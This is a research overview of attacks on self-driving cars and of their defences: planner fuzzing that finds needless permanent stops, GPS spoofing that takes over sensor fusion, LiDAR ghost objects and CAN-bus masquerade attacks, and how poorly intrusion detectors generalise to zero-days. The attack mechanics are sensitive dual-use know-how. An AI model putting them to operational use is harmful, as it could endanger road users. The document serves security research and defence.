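The lane is empty and the car would fit, but Apollo calculates that there is no room and stops the car permanently. The boxes can be up to five metres apart along the road, which makes them look less like a trap.

This attack works on Apollo only under fairly narrow conditions. Any lane at least 2.91 metres wide leaves the car enough room even with boxes right at both edges. On a 2.7-metre lane, boxes placed equally far out must each be within about 10 centimetres of the edge. Autoware has a similar flaw that is much easier to exploit because its buffer is 1.2 metres. With boxes at both edges, even a 3.5-metre lane has only 1.1 metres left.

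When Wan and colleagues ran the full Autoware system in a simulator, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. They also marked out a 3.5-metre lane in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and manually drove a Lincoln down the lane while recording its LiDAR data. Autoware decided to stop in every frame of the recording. The flaw therefore does not depend on the simulator's clean data, although Autoware never drove the Lincoln.

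### The nine flaws and the developers' response

PlanFuzz found seven flaws in Apollo, in both version 3.0 and version 5.0, and two in Autoware.

| System | Situation | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside a narrow lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following closely | Car gives up the lane change and may never arrive |
| Apollo | Passing an obstacle by using the oncoming lane | A vehicle or object in front of the obstacle | Permanent stop |
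| Apollo | Passing an obstacle by using the oncoming lane | A box off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic lights | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
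| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles in other lanes | Emergency stop |

Only one of the nine, the box that keeps Apollo from using the oncoming lane, looks like a coding mistake. The other eight come from cautious settings or guesses about what others will do. At a four-way stop, for example, Apollo waits for every vehicle and bicycle that arrived first. It counts anything within five metres of the centre of a lane as waiting its turn, including parked bicycles. Apollo has time limits to end such waits, but two bicycles are enough to stop these from working.

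Anyone could read these settings in the published code. But a buffer of 0.4 metres is a sensible precaution, and a reviewer would see the problem only by considering it together with a narrow lane, a wide car and an object on each side. Shrinking the buffer would let the car through but also bring it closer to real obstacles. Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed, since a slow car needs less room, but they leave the design to future work.

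Wan and colleagues informed 24 companies that develop self-driving vehicles. Their paper's main text mentions no reply from Baidu or Autoware's developers, and no fix. All seven Apollo flaws were still present in version 6.0, the latest at the time. In the talk *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems*, co-author Chen (2023) said that his group's disclosures had led more than 30 companies to begin investigations. That figure covers all the group's work, including attacks on sensors and lane detection, so we can't tell from it how many companies investigated their planners.

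The study also did not test Waymo or any other commercial service whose code is private. It cites a passenger's video of a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, which led the team to suspect that the planner was at fault, but Waymo published no official explanation.

### Fuzzing since 2022

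Researchers have searched driving software more broadly since the PlanFuzz study in 2022. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the planner in Apollo 7.0, the next major version after those in the PlanFuzz study. They combined 30 kinds of change in the driving situation, such as going from lane following to a traffic light, with one other vehicle that could brake, accelerate or cut in. Their search prioritised scenes by the distance to the other vehicle and by how far the car strayed from the centre and direction of its lane. In 20,635 tests they found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes.

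At least 407 of the 520 fall into categories in which the car stayed put or failed to complete its task, rather than hitting something. In one case, Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, which only the stop-sign part of the program can remove. If the car calculates a new route after its nose has crossed the line, the program switches to ordinary lane following, so the wall remains and the car stays stopped. In another case, Apollo did not change lanes because the centre of the next lane was 3.88 metres away, over its limit of 3.8 metres.

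The team patched four of the 15 causes, and those problems disappeared without obvious side effects. They did not place boxes or bicycles beside the road, so their results do not show whether version 7.0 still has the PlanFuzz flaws.

Other recent tools mainly find more violations in the same time. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes Causal-Fuzzer, which found an average of 110 violations in ten hours in one type of scenario, compared with 7 for random testing. Many violations can share a cause, as Kim's 520 did, so such counts are a poor measure of the number of separate flaws. According to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), researchers have also begun to use language models to invent test scenes.

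Companies may find these tools hard to adopt. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners who reviewed one such fuzzer found it promising. But a fuzzer needs to move objects such as boxes within a scene, and many of their test scenes were recordings of real drives that they could not freely change.

### When the planner is a neural network

Apollo's and Autoware's planners consist of hand-written rules. In 2022, Wan and colleagues could still dismiss learned planners as experimental, but some newer systems drive with a single neural network.

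Research models of this kind often fail even without an attacker. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five of them in simulated scenes based on real traffic, and the best, UniAD, succeeded in only 47% of the scenes. Another model, VAD, came closest to the paths of human drivers in recorded data, with an average error of 0.89 metres, but UniAD did better when the models drove in simulation and their decisions affected what happened next. Comparing a model with recordings can therefore miss flaws that appear only when it drives. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) found that both models drove well in ordinary traffic but notably worse when surrounding vehicles behaved adversarially. Both are research models, so neither study measures the failure rate of a commercial robotaxi.

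Finding a bad scene may even be easier with a network than with written rules, because a tester with access to the network can calculate how a small change in its input would alter its output. Wan and colleagues expect that this calculation could replace their measure of closeness to a stop.

Once found, a flaw like this is harder to fix in a neural network. When Apollo stops for two boxes, an engineer can find the line that sets the buffer to 0.4 metres and change it. A network's tendency to stop arises from a very large number of learned values, all of which also help it to drive in other situations. The developers can retrain it with examples of harmless boxes, but they then have to check that it still stops for dangerous ones and that nothing else has got worse. They also cannot be sure that they have removed the flaw rather than just taught the network about those particular boxes.

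Wan and colleagues counted two violations as separate flaws if different branches of the code caused them. Wan's dissertation adds a tool that finds root causes automatically and saves more than 98.5% of the manual work. A neural network has no such branches, which makes its flaws difficult to count. Ten scenes that cause needless stops might reflect one weakness or ten.

### True readings and a bad decision

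A physical-consistency check would find nothing wrong in the two-box scene. The camera and LiDAR detect the boxes at their true positions. The planner orders a stop, the brakes slow the car as ordered, and the wheel sensors and satellite positions show matching deceleration. Every residual, the difference between a measured value and the one the physical model predicts, stays within its normal range.

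In the PlanFuzz attacks, the planner responds wrongly to a true description of the road. Making the check more sensitive wouldn't help, because there is no discrepancy to detect. Comparing the plan with the commands could expose an intruder in the car's network, but it wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the plan itself is to stop. A false obstacle created by spoofing could cause the same braking, but there would be a false reading to find.

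### Rules on what the car may do

One defence is to check the car's decisions as well as its readings. A monitor could forbid the car to stop without an explanation, just as a physical check rejects readings in which the car jumps ten metres in a tenth of a second. Such a rule works without a description of the attack or evidence that anyone intended harm. Chen notes in a statement from UC Irvine (2022) that the car can't tell such intent from a box.

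The simplest version is a timer, which Kim and colleagues used in testing. They recorded a failure whenever the car stayed still beyond a set limit, unless it was meant to be parking. That caught the imaginary wall at the stop sign, and on the road it would catch the permanent stops that PlanFuzz found. But a timer would react too late to an emergency stop. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 3.3 seconds, and the driver behind may hit it long before any reasonable timer runs out. A timer also can't distinguish a needless wait from a traffic jam.

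A faster monitor could use the planning invariants to check whether a stop is justified as soon as the planner calls for it. If no object is in the car's lane or heading for it, and no red light or other traffic rule requires a stop, the stop is unexplained and the monitor would raise an alarm. It would do so at once for the stop caused by the two boxes.

But the monitor then has to distinguish reasonable stops from unreasonable ones, which the planner failed to do. If its designers give it the same 0.4-metre buffer as the planner, it will accept the planner's unnecessary stops. If they make it ignore everything outside the lane, it will flag an error when the car brakes for a child on the kerb who is about to run out. Somebody also has to write a rule for each situation, and eight situations do not cover all of driving. If the car uses a network that goes straight from images to a path,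 the monitor may also need its own perception software, because the network may not supply a list of objects to check.

Such a rule is therefore better suited to raising an alarm than to overruling the planner. Wrongly cancelling a necessary stop could kill someone, whereas a needless stop blocks traffic. Calling a person for help may not solve the problem either. The stuck Waymo taxi called for remote help twice, and according to Wan and colleagues, the help made matters worse before a road crew arrived.

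A rule on behaviour also depends on accurate sensor readings. If an attacker uses a laser to create a false car in the lane, the rule will accept the stop as justified. A physical check might expose the false car, but it would accept the real boxes. A monitor therefore needs both the physical check to test whether an obstacle is real and the rule to test whether it is a reason to stop.

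## GPS and LiDAR spoofing

A sensor can give a false reading even when its software has no flaw. Light travels 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so when a LiDAR pulse returns after 200 nanoseconds, the sensor records a surface 30 metres away. If a pulse from an attacker's laser arrives at that moment, the sensor records the same surface even though the road is empty. An attacker can spoof a GPS receiver in a similar way, because it calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from satellites.

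*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classes false LiDAR pulses as "in-band", meaning they are the kind of signal the sensor is designed to measure. Out-of-band signals are any other kind, such as sound that makes an accelerometer register motion by shaking its tiny moving parts. Engineers can shield an accelerometer from sound, but they can't shield a LiDAR from laser light without stopping it from measuring anything.

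Another option is to mark genuine signals so that receivers can recognise them. Civilian GPS signals carry no such mark, as Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) point out in *Drift with Devil*. Adding one would require changing both satellites and receivers. An attacker could still record genuine signals and replay them, because the delay alone would make the arrival times wrong. The same paper cites an investigation that found 9,883 real-world cases of GPS spoofing affecting the navigation systems of 1,311 civilian ships in Russia.

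### Why one false position usually has little effect

A self-driving car uses other sensors besides GPS to locate itself. Shen and colleagues studied the localisation software in Baidu's Apollo, which combines GPS with inertial sensors and LiDAR scans matched to a detailed map. Baidu measured position errors of about 5 centimetres on real roads.

The software combines these sources with a Kalman filter. The filter uses the inertial readings, which arrive 200 times a second, to predict where the car should be. Whenever a LiDAR position (five times a second) or a GPS position (once a second) comes in, it moves its estimate part of the way towards the new position. In one dimension, that part is:

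K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the uncertainty of the estimate and R is the uncertainty of the new measurement, both expressed as the square of the typical error. An outlier test first discards any measurement that is too far from the estimate, usually more than 1.96 × √(P + R) away.

Suppose the typical error is 5 centimetres for the estimate and 10 centimetres for the GPS position. Then P is 0.0025 square metres and R is 0.01 square metres, so K is 0.2 and the filter discards any GPS position more than 22 centimetres from the estimate. An attacker who stays just within that limit shifts the estimate by a fifth of the distance, or about 4 centimetres. Five LiDAR positions then arrive before the next GPS position and pull the estimate back.

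The team searched each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recording of a drive in Sunnyvale, California, for the most harmful series of false GPS positions. The smallest error that would put a car off the road was 0.895 metres, on a local street. In 76% of the stretches, even the most harmful series caused a smaller error than that.

### The take-over effect

In 14% of the stretches, however, the error grew exponentially to more than 2 metres. The formula shows how this can start. Suppose the LiDAR has been matching the map poorly and the typical error of the estimate has risen to 30 centimetres. P is now 0.09, K is 0.9, and the filter accepts GPS positions up to 62 centimetres away. A single false position can shift the estimate by 56 centimetres, more than twelve times as far as before.

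When the LiDAR position is uncertain, it also corrects the estimate less. The estimate drifts further from the correct LiDAR position until the outlier test discards that position. The false GPS signal is then the filter's only outside source, so the attacker can shift the estimate as far as they like. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

The researchers traced the take-over effect to ordinary sensor noise. In an artificial recording without sensor noise, the worst error was under 8 centimetres. In the real recording, take-overs tended to occur when the estimate and the LiDAR position were both unusually uncertain, though the correlations were moderate (0.42 and 0.44). Engineers use fusion to compensate for this noise. By 2020 GPS spoofing was well known in the field, but many regarded fusion as a defence against it. If Apollo's developers did too, the take-over effect was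 a zero-day in their software.

An attacker outside the car cannot see how uncertain the filter is, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, begins with a small constant error and increases it quickly only once the car visibly starts to drift. The car drifts in the opposite direction to the false position, so if the software calculates that the car is a metre right of the lane's centre, it steers a metre left. Apollo's cameras do not prevent this, because its perception software only reports obstacles, while localisation determines the car's position in the lane.

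### FusionRipper's success rates

Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper on six recordings of real drives. They counted an attempt as successful if the error became large enough to put the car off the road or into the oncoming lane.

| | Off the road | Into the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
| Error needed on a local road | 0.895 m | 2.405 m |
| Error needed on a highway | 1.945 m | 2.855 m |
| Success rate, average of six recordings | 98.6% | 95.9% |
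| Success rate, worst recording | 97% | 91.3% |
| Success rate with settings chosen on other recordings | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Success rate of random false positions, one recording | 3.7% | 0.2% |

The averages and worst cases are for an attacker who can keep going for two minutes, although successful attempts took less than 35 seconds on average. They are also based on the best settings for each recording, which the team found by trying every combination and a real attacker would not know in advance. The rates of 84.2% and 80.7% are a fairer guide, because the team chose the settings using four recordings and tested them on a fifth.

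The team tested the attack on six recordings and in a simulator, because of the cost of attacking a real car and the legal restrictions on GPS spoofing. Five of the recordings lacked the map that Apollo's LiDAR needs, so the researchers substituted perfect LiDAR positions, which should have made the attack harder. When they ran all of Apollo in the simulator, the car hit a road barrier in one scene and a stop sign in another.

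It is unclear whether the attack would work on other companies' cars, such as Waymo's, because Apollo's was the only production-grade localisation software that the researchers could obtain. Two fusion programs written for general robotics did worse than Apollo's, but they were so unstable that even random false positions usually defeated them.

### Checking the position against the lane markings

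*Drift with Devil* suggested a defence that needs no new hardware. Cars with lane-keeping assistance already use a camera to find the lane markings and measure how far the car is from the centre of its lane. A self-driving car can calculate the same distance from its estimated position and its map. If the two results differ by a metre, at least one is wrong.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) built this check, which they call LD3, in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*. It compares the camera's result with the fused position rather than with GPS, because GPS is often inaccurate in normal driving and would cause false alarms. The differences go into a CUSUM, a running sum that ignores small differences but adds up persistent ones. For instance, with an allowance of 0.3 metres and an alarm threshold of 1 metre, differences of 0.1 and 0.2 metres leave the sum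 at zero. If the next three are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 metres, the sum rises to 0.2, then 0.6, then 1.2, which triggers the alarm.

LD3 detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks in the team's tests and raised no false alarms. It detected them when the car was, on average, less than half a metre off course, and always before the car touched a lane line. SAVIOR, which predicts the car's motion from its controls, did only slightly better than random guessing on the same data. Its designers had tested it on small vehicles such as drones, with errors of 5 to 10 metres. For the car, an error of 1 or 2 metres was already dangerous, and a car's motion on fast or winding roads is hard to model that precisely.

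Detecting an attack does not by itself protect the car, which still has to steer while it brakes to a stop. At 26.3 metres per second, the average speed in one of the highway recordings, stopping takes about 6.6 seconds if the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared. When the car braked but kept using the false position, more than 75% of the attacks on that recording still succeeded. LD3 instead steers by a blend of the camera's result and the fused position, giving less weight to whichever shows the larger deviation from the lane's centre. With this method, only 4 of the 562 attacks pushed the car over a lane line, and in all 562 it stopped inside its lane.

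The researchers also tested LD3 in a car park on a car-like vehicle 2.7 metres long. They inserted the error directly into the vehicle's software rather than transmitting a false GPS signal. At 2 and 4 metres per second, the vehicle detected the attack and stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre. Without LD3, it kept drifting until someone pressed the emergency button.

LD3's perfect detection rate comes from 562 attacks on only four recorded drives, which is far too little driving to show how often it would raise a false alarm in a year of taxi service. Worn or missing lane markings are another difficulty. The extended version of the paper reports good results on a night-time drive. It also examines 1,813 starting points for attacks, of which only 15 led to success on a stretch without lane markings. That low number depends on the fact that FusionRipper cannot choose where a take-over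 happens. The team did not test an attacker who deceives the camera and the GPS receiver together. Misleading patterns on the road can fool lane detection, but the attacker would have to lay them in advance without knowing where the filter will become uncertain.

### How a false object can reach the brakes

A false position affects the steering almost directly, whereas a false object has to pass through several more stages. Zhang and colleagues trace errors through these stages in their survey. They rate each error on qualities such as how precisely the attacker controls it, how many frames it lasts and how close to the car it appears, then set out what the next stage requires.

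Sensor fusion is usually the first obstacle for a ghost vehicle made of false LiDAR points, because the camera shows an empty road. If the ghost passes fusion, the tracker must detect it in several frames, though not in every one, because trackers are designed to bridge short gaps. Prediction requires a steady, moving track. Apollo smooths an object's track before predicting its course and may skip prediction if the object is hardly moving, as with the ghost of a parked car. Finally, the planner brakes hard only if the ghost, or its predicted course, comes close enough to the car.

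To bypass tracking and prediction, an attacker would need to create a ghost less than 5 metres away. Spoofing newer sensors at that distance is difficult, partly because it takes so many points. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 20 degrees of the LiDAR's view at 5 metres but less than 3 degrees at 40 metres, and its apparent height shrinks by about the same factor. A convincing ghost at 5 metres therefore needs roughly sixty times as many correctly placed points as one at 40 metres.

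This limit protects a car less at high speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 33 metres to stop, so a stationary ghost 30 metres ahead in its lane would require an emergency stop. The attacker would still have to prevent the car from rejecting the ghost when its camera shows no obstacle, and keep the ghost in place in front of a fast-moving car.

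Published attacks often leave out some of these stages. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the survey, researchers had tested only 4 against sensor fusion. For many attacks, researchers also report success in single frames. In an earlier study, Zhang and others attacked trajectory prediction and found it much harder to maintain an error over six frames than to cause it in one. A high success rate against a detection network is therefore weak evidence that an attack can change how a car moves.

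### Twelve overlooked routes

Zhang and colleagues also identified twelve attack routes that earlier research had largely overlooked, and tested three of them on recorded driving data with research software.

In the first, they made the software relabel a nearby car as a "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, dropped the car's track. The new track was too short for the system to make a prediction, even though it could still detect the vehicle. The attacker only has to make the software misclassify the car for a moment, not hide it.

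In the second route, LiDAR data reached the fusion software one second late, and the software missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. The third route, like FusionRipper, began with a false position. An error of less than a metre in the car's own position shifted the apparent paths of the vehicles around it, and in one scene the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. GPS spoofing could therefore cause needless braking as well as drifting.

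An attacker could also combine LiDAR spoofing with the planning flaws that PlanFuzz found, by creating ghost boxes beside the road instead of putting real ones there. The team did not test this attack, but it would avoid the need for a close, dense ghost in the lane.

The three experiments show that these errors can spread, but not that an attacker could produce them on the road. The analysis also relies on ratings that are expert judgements, not measurements. Fifteen researchers each reviewed the analysis of a paper they knew well. They mostly found it correct, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty.

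### Current sensors and production cars

Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, known as a fingerprint. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on different cars from interfering with each other. The features also make spoofing harder, because a false pulse has to match the sensor's timing or pattern.

Neither feature stops an attacker who floods the sensor with pulses instead of faking a particular object. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) reports that, in earlier tests, a car under such an attack could still fail to detect pedestrians. Flooding is easier to notice than a fake object because it scrambles the whole scene, but a car that detects that its LiDAR is unusable still has to find pedestrians with its other sensors.

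Recent papers disagree about how practical it is to create ghosts. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing detection software, describes a roadside spoofer as a realistic threat and cites experiments that added thousands of false points to a frame. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes such attacks as hard to sustain against moving vehicles, because they need precise aim, tight timing and continuous contact with the sensor. Both can be right, because adding many false points to one frame does not necessarily produce a ghost that stays steady across frames. Each paper's emphasis also supports its own contribution. *ATLAS* is more useful if the threat is realistic, and *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* proposes a different attack that avoids these difficulties.

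Attackers may also try to deceive the sensors used to detect them. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tests in simulation whether matching false signals to the camera and the LiDAR could make sensor fusion accept an object that isn't there. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) use false LiDAR points to mislead software that finds its position by matching successive scans. Earlier attacks of this type often failed in cities, where buildings provide many true points to match, but theirs succeeded there more often. In the FusionRipper tests, the LiDAR corrected the false GPS positions, so a successful attack on both would remove that correction.

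Nagata and colleagues also propose a software defence that calculates the car's movement from its inertial sensors alone and compares this with the movement implied by the LiDAR scans. They report that it accurately detects the spoofing, including their own attack, and reduces the resulting drift. Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR do not affect an inertial sensor, so it is a useful independent source. Sound can disturb an inertial sensor, but Xiao and colleagues found no demonstration from more than 7.7 metres away, and the attacker has to know the sensor's resonant frequency.

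None of this shows how a robotaxi in service would fare, and no 2026 test that spoofs the LiDAR of a production self-driving car appears to be public. The difficulty of aiming at a moving car may be the best protection robotaxis have against false objects. The attack in *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* would remove that protection by hiding malicious code inside the LiDAR, so that an outside signal would only have to activate the code. The car's own sensor would then produce the false points, however fast the car was moving.

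## Why attack signatures miss zero-days

A carmaker that cannot find every flaw in advance can still try to notice when someone exploits one. The traditional method looks for signatures, which are stored patterns of known attacks. Snort and Suricata, which many organisations use to monitor their networks, work this way. Signatures can also catch some attacks on a car's CAN bus, but they miss any attack that resembles none of the stored patterns.

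### Matching messages against a list

Suppose defenders have studied the diagnostic message that disabled the Jeep's brakes. Mechanics normally send such messages to stationary cars, so the defenders can store a signature for any diagnostic command that reaches the brake controller while the wheels are turning. A detector on the bus reads each message, records its identifier, data and arrival time, and compares these with every stored pattern. If one matches, the detector raises an alarm that names the attack; otherwise it treats the message as harmless.

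Other rules concern timing. Control units typically send each kind of message at a fixed rate, as *Phantom of the Masquerade* (2026) explains. Suppose a sensor reports the steering angle every 10 milliseconds, or ten times per tenth of a second. An attacker who floods the bus with a forged report every millisecond raises that number to 110. A rule that allows up to 13, to tolerate small delays, catches the flood at once.

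A more careful attacker silences the real sensor first. This is possible because CAN has a safety feature that stops a unit from transmitting if it keeps causing errors. Each failed transmission adds 8 to a counter, and the unit leaves the bus when the counter passes 255, so 32 failures in a row are enough. *Kicking CAN Down the Road* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security, describes how an attacker can cause these errors by transmitting at the same moment as the victim. The attacker then sends a forged report every 10 milliseconds, with the usual identifier and format but an angle of 12 degrees instead of the true 2. Ten reports still arrive in each tenth of a second, so the rule raises no alarm.

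Researchers call this a masquerade attack. According to *ATHENA* (2025), the attacker needs enough control over one unit to silence it and full control over another to send the forgeries. *Benchmarking Frameworks and Comparative Studies of Controller Area Network (CAN) Intrusion Detection* (2024), a review of such detectors, finds that timing rules are useful against added or missing messages but may be unsuitable for masquerades. A signature for the forged value would not help either, because twelve degrees is an ordinary steering angle and the detector would raise an alarm on many bends.

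Papers differ on whether the timing rule is a signature. *CANShield* (2022) includes message frequency among the things a signature-based detector can check, while *Exploiting the Shape of CAN Data for In-Vehicle Intrusion Detection* (2018) puts frequency checks in a separate category. The rule describes normal traffic rather than an attack, so it can catch a flood that nobody has seen before, but it misses attacks that don't disturb the timing.

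### A signature needs an earlier attack

To write a signature, an analyst needs a recording of the attack or a technical description of the flaw. The analyst looks for a feature that every instance of the attack shares and harmless traffic lacks, tests the signature on normal traffic, and sends it to the detectors. Defenders have neither a recording nor a description of a zero-day, so they can't write a signature for it.

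Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a library that many programs use to keep logs. If an attacker got a certain kind of text into a log entry, the library could fetch code from a remote server and run it. Jibunoh and colleagues report that the flaw was present in affected systems for more than eight years before it was disclosed, and they know of no learned detector that detected it in that time. Once the flaw was public, several vendors could immediately detect variations of the attack.

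Signatures are still worth having. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, describes them as accurate, although they need frequent updates. Their alarms can also name the attack, so the operator knows how to respond. In cars, signatures may be most useful just after a flaw stops being a zero-day, when the maker knows about it but many owners are still waiting for the patch. A signature for the PerfektBlue exploit, for example, could have protected some cars that had not received the update.

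A signature can still catch a zero-day attack if the intruder uses a known technique after breaking in. If an attacker reached the Jeep's bus through a new flaw in the radio and then sent the same diagnostic command to the brakes, the command would match the stored pattern. The defenders would learn about the intrusion but not the flaw that allowed it.

### Where the novelty lies

In a review published in May 2026, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju examined, among other questions, how often attackers do something familiar after using an unknown flaw. They began with 42 incidents from a four-year period, collected from public databases and security companies' reports. For each incident, they recorded the flaw, its root cause and the attacker's method, then decided what was new about the attack.

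They then added two larger public lists, one of 380 flaws from Google's Project Zero and one of 892 from the website ZERO-DAY.cz. Together the three sources contain 937 different flaws. The researchers first sorted these into categories with ChatGPT, then checked every label by hand.

Jibunoh and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability was new but the attacker's behaviour was not. The Log4Shell attackers wanted to run their own code on someone else's computer, which is a very old aim, but doing it through a logging library was new. Even the flaws were mostly of familiar types. Memory errors, such as the buffer overflows common at Pwn2Own, accounted for 268 of the 380 on Google's list.

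This conclusion has less support than 937 records would provide, because the researchers examined the source of novelty only in the 42 incidents and relied on their own reading of each. Part of the result is also true by definition, since every zero-day attack involves an unknown flaw. The claim about behaviour is not true by definition, but it is plausible, because an attacker who has a secret way in has little reason to invent something new to do afterwards.

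The conclusion is less certain for cars. Most of the records concern enterprise software, where attackers usually want data or money. The two large lists also contain no hardware flaws, although such flaws made up about 17% of the 42 incidents, so the lists would leave out a weakness in how a LiDAR measures distance. No malicious takeover of a self-driving car in service is on public record, so nobody can yet say whether the attackers would behave in a familiar way.

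### Detectors that learn from examples

Many researchers hope to replace signatures with machine learning. Some train a detector on labelled attacks, hoping it will recognise related ones. Others use anomaly detection, in which the detector is trained only on normal traffic and flags whatever looks different. The 2024 review of CAN detectors cites an earlier survey in which 38 of 41 detectors used anomaly detection.

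Jibunoh and colleagues argue that these detectors may flag unusual events unrelated to any unknown flaw and may miss a zero-day attack that looks statistically normal. If a flaw lets an intruder skip a login check, for example, the intruder's later requests can look just like a legitimate user's. Papers on these detectors often claim that they can catch zero-days because a new attack should look unusual, but Jibunoh and colleagues object that this confuses a new flaw with new behaviour. They recommend putting more effort into finding the flaws themselves.

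Their objection is sound, but anomaly detection can still help against some zero-days. Behaviour familiar to security analysts can still be unusual for the computer under attack. If a web server suddenly fetches a program from an unfamiliar machine, for example, a detector could flag it without any information about Log4j. Anomaly detection may also work better in a car than in an office. Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, in *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (2011), point out that industrial control networks have a fixed layout and regular patterns of communication, which make anything unusual easier to see. The same is true of a CAN bus. However, the objection does mean that a detector's success with unusual traffic doesn't measure its success with zero-days.

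### Withholding a known attack

Researchers cannot test a detector on attacks that nobody knows, so they usually leave a known attack out of its training data and test it on that. Amara Korba, Boualouache and Ghamri-Doudane (2024) did this in *Zero-X* with a two-stage system for connected vehicles. The first stage is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record of network traffic and then tries to reconstruct it. They trained it only on normal traffic, so it reconstructs unfamiliar traffic badly, and a large error marks the record as malicious. The second stage sorts the malicious records using a boundary learned around the examples of each known attack, and it labels any record outside all the boundaries a zero-day.

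For each test, the team removed one type of attack from the second stage's training data and then presented it as new. They tested eight types from a 5G test network and three from a test with two vehicles. When the withheld attack was a scan, which probes a computer for open connections, the system was right 94 to 99% of the time. On the vehicle data, it did well with two types, but its accuracy was only 62 to 72% with the third, a flood of data packets. With a slow-rate attack, which ties up a server by holding many connections open, its accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Amara Korba and colleagues attribute this to the attack's resemblance to another kind of flood that was still in the training data.

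Withholding an attack from training is a weak stand-in for a zero-day. All the attacks in both collections are scans or attempts to overload a computer, and an attacker can flood one without knowing of any secret flaw in it. None forges a steering angle or a position. The autoencoder had never trained on attacks, so withholding one made no difference to it. The test therefore measured whether the second stage would label an attack as new, not whether the system would detect it.

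The designers also know in advance which attacks they will withhold, and this can influence their choices. *FAST-IDS* (2025), another detector for connected and self-driving vehicles, was trained on ten types of attack and tested on ten others. Its accuracy on the new types ranged from 50% to 100%. But its developers had tried several alarm thresholds and kept the one that best balanced performance on the known attacks and the supposedly unknown ones, which they couldn't do for a real zero-day.

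Detectors perform worse on harder tests. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) withheld whole families of attack from detectors for ordinary computer networks. He set each detector to raise false alarms on about 1% of harmless traffic. He also tested the detectors on known attacks with slightly altered timing and packet sizes, because researchers sometimes use such variations as artificial zero-days.

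| Detector | Known attacks caught | Altered known attacks caught (worst case) | Unseen families caught (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 22.8% |
| Isolation forest, normal traffic only | – | – | 10.5% |
| Autoencoder, normal traffic only | – | – | 4.6% |

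Random forest and XGBoost combine the results of many decision trees, and the next two detectors are small neural networks. All four easily caught the altered attacks, so a developer who used those attacks as artificial zero-days would have badly overestimated the detectors. All four also caught one unseen family, distributed floods, probably because the training data still included ordinary floods. The transformer caught 88% of one unseen family in one training run and none of it in the other four, although the runs differed only in the random choices made in training. On a second dataset the two tree-based detectors did better, at 83% and 71%, but the convolutional network caught only 29%.

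The detectors that learned only from normal traffic did worst, although in theory they should be the best prepared for new attacks. Zaro explains that harmless traffic includes many rare, odd events. To keep false alarms at 1%, the detector can flag only events stranger than almost all of these, and most attacks are not that strange. A car's monitor would need a far lower false-alarm rate because it checks readings many times a second.

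High scores in earlier papers may also reflect how researchers divided their data. One attack can produce thousands of almost identical records. If researchers shuffle them and split them between the training and test sets, the detector only has to recognise records like those it was trained on. Campos reproduced a score of 0.997 out of 1 this way on a popular dataset. When he kept each attack entirely in one set or the other, the best score fell to 0.596. Much of that fall came from errors in the dataset, since a corrected version gave 0.949. In another dataset, one detector was surprisingly good at recognising a web attack that analysts normally identify from page content, which the data did not include. Campos suspects it had learned some quirk of the laboratory where the attacks took place.

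### From causes to effects

After the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial controllers, Cárdenas and colleagues proposed that defenders watch the physical system instead. Stuxnet used four zero-days, carried stolen security certificates and hid its changes from anyone who inspected the controllers. Antivirus software would not have stopped it, and it had probably been spreading for more than a year when a company in Belarus found it in June 2010. Cárdenas and colleagues argue that attackers may be able to hide how they got in, but not their final goal, which is to make a physical system do something harmful.

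For cars, the argument is that an attacker may get in through any of many flaws, but can cause a crash only by making the car move wrongly, which it can do in only a few ways. Three numbers describe a car's motion on a flat road at any moment: its forward speed, its sideways speed and its rate of turn. The defender needs to know how these depend on the steering, throttle and brakes, and does not need a list of flaws.

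In the masquerade attack, the forged report gives a steering angle of 12 degrees when the true angle is 2. At a given speed, a car turns roughly six times as fast at 12 degrees as at 2, so the motion sensor would measure a rate of turn that doesn't match the report, even though the message had the right format and arrived on time.

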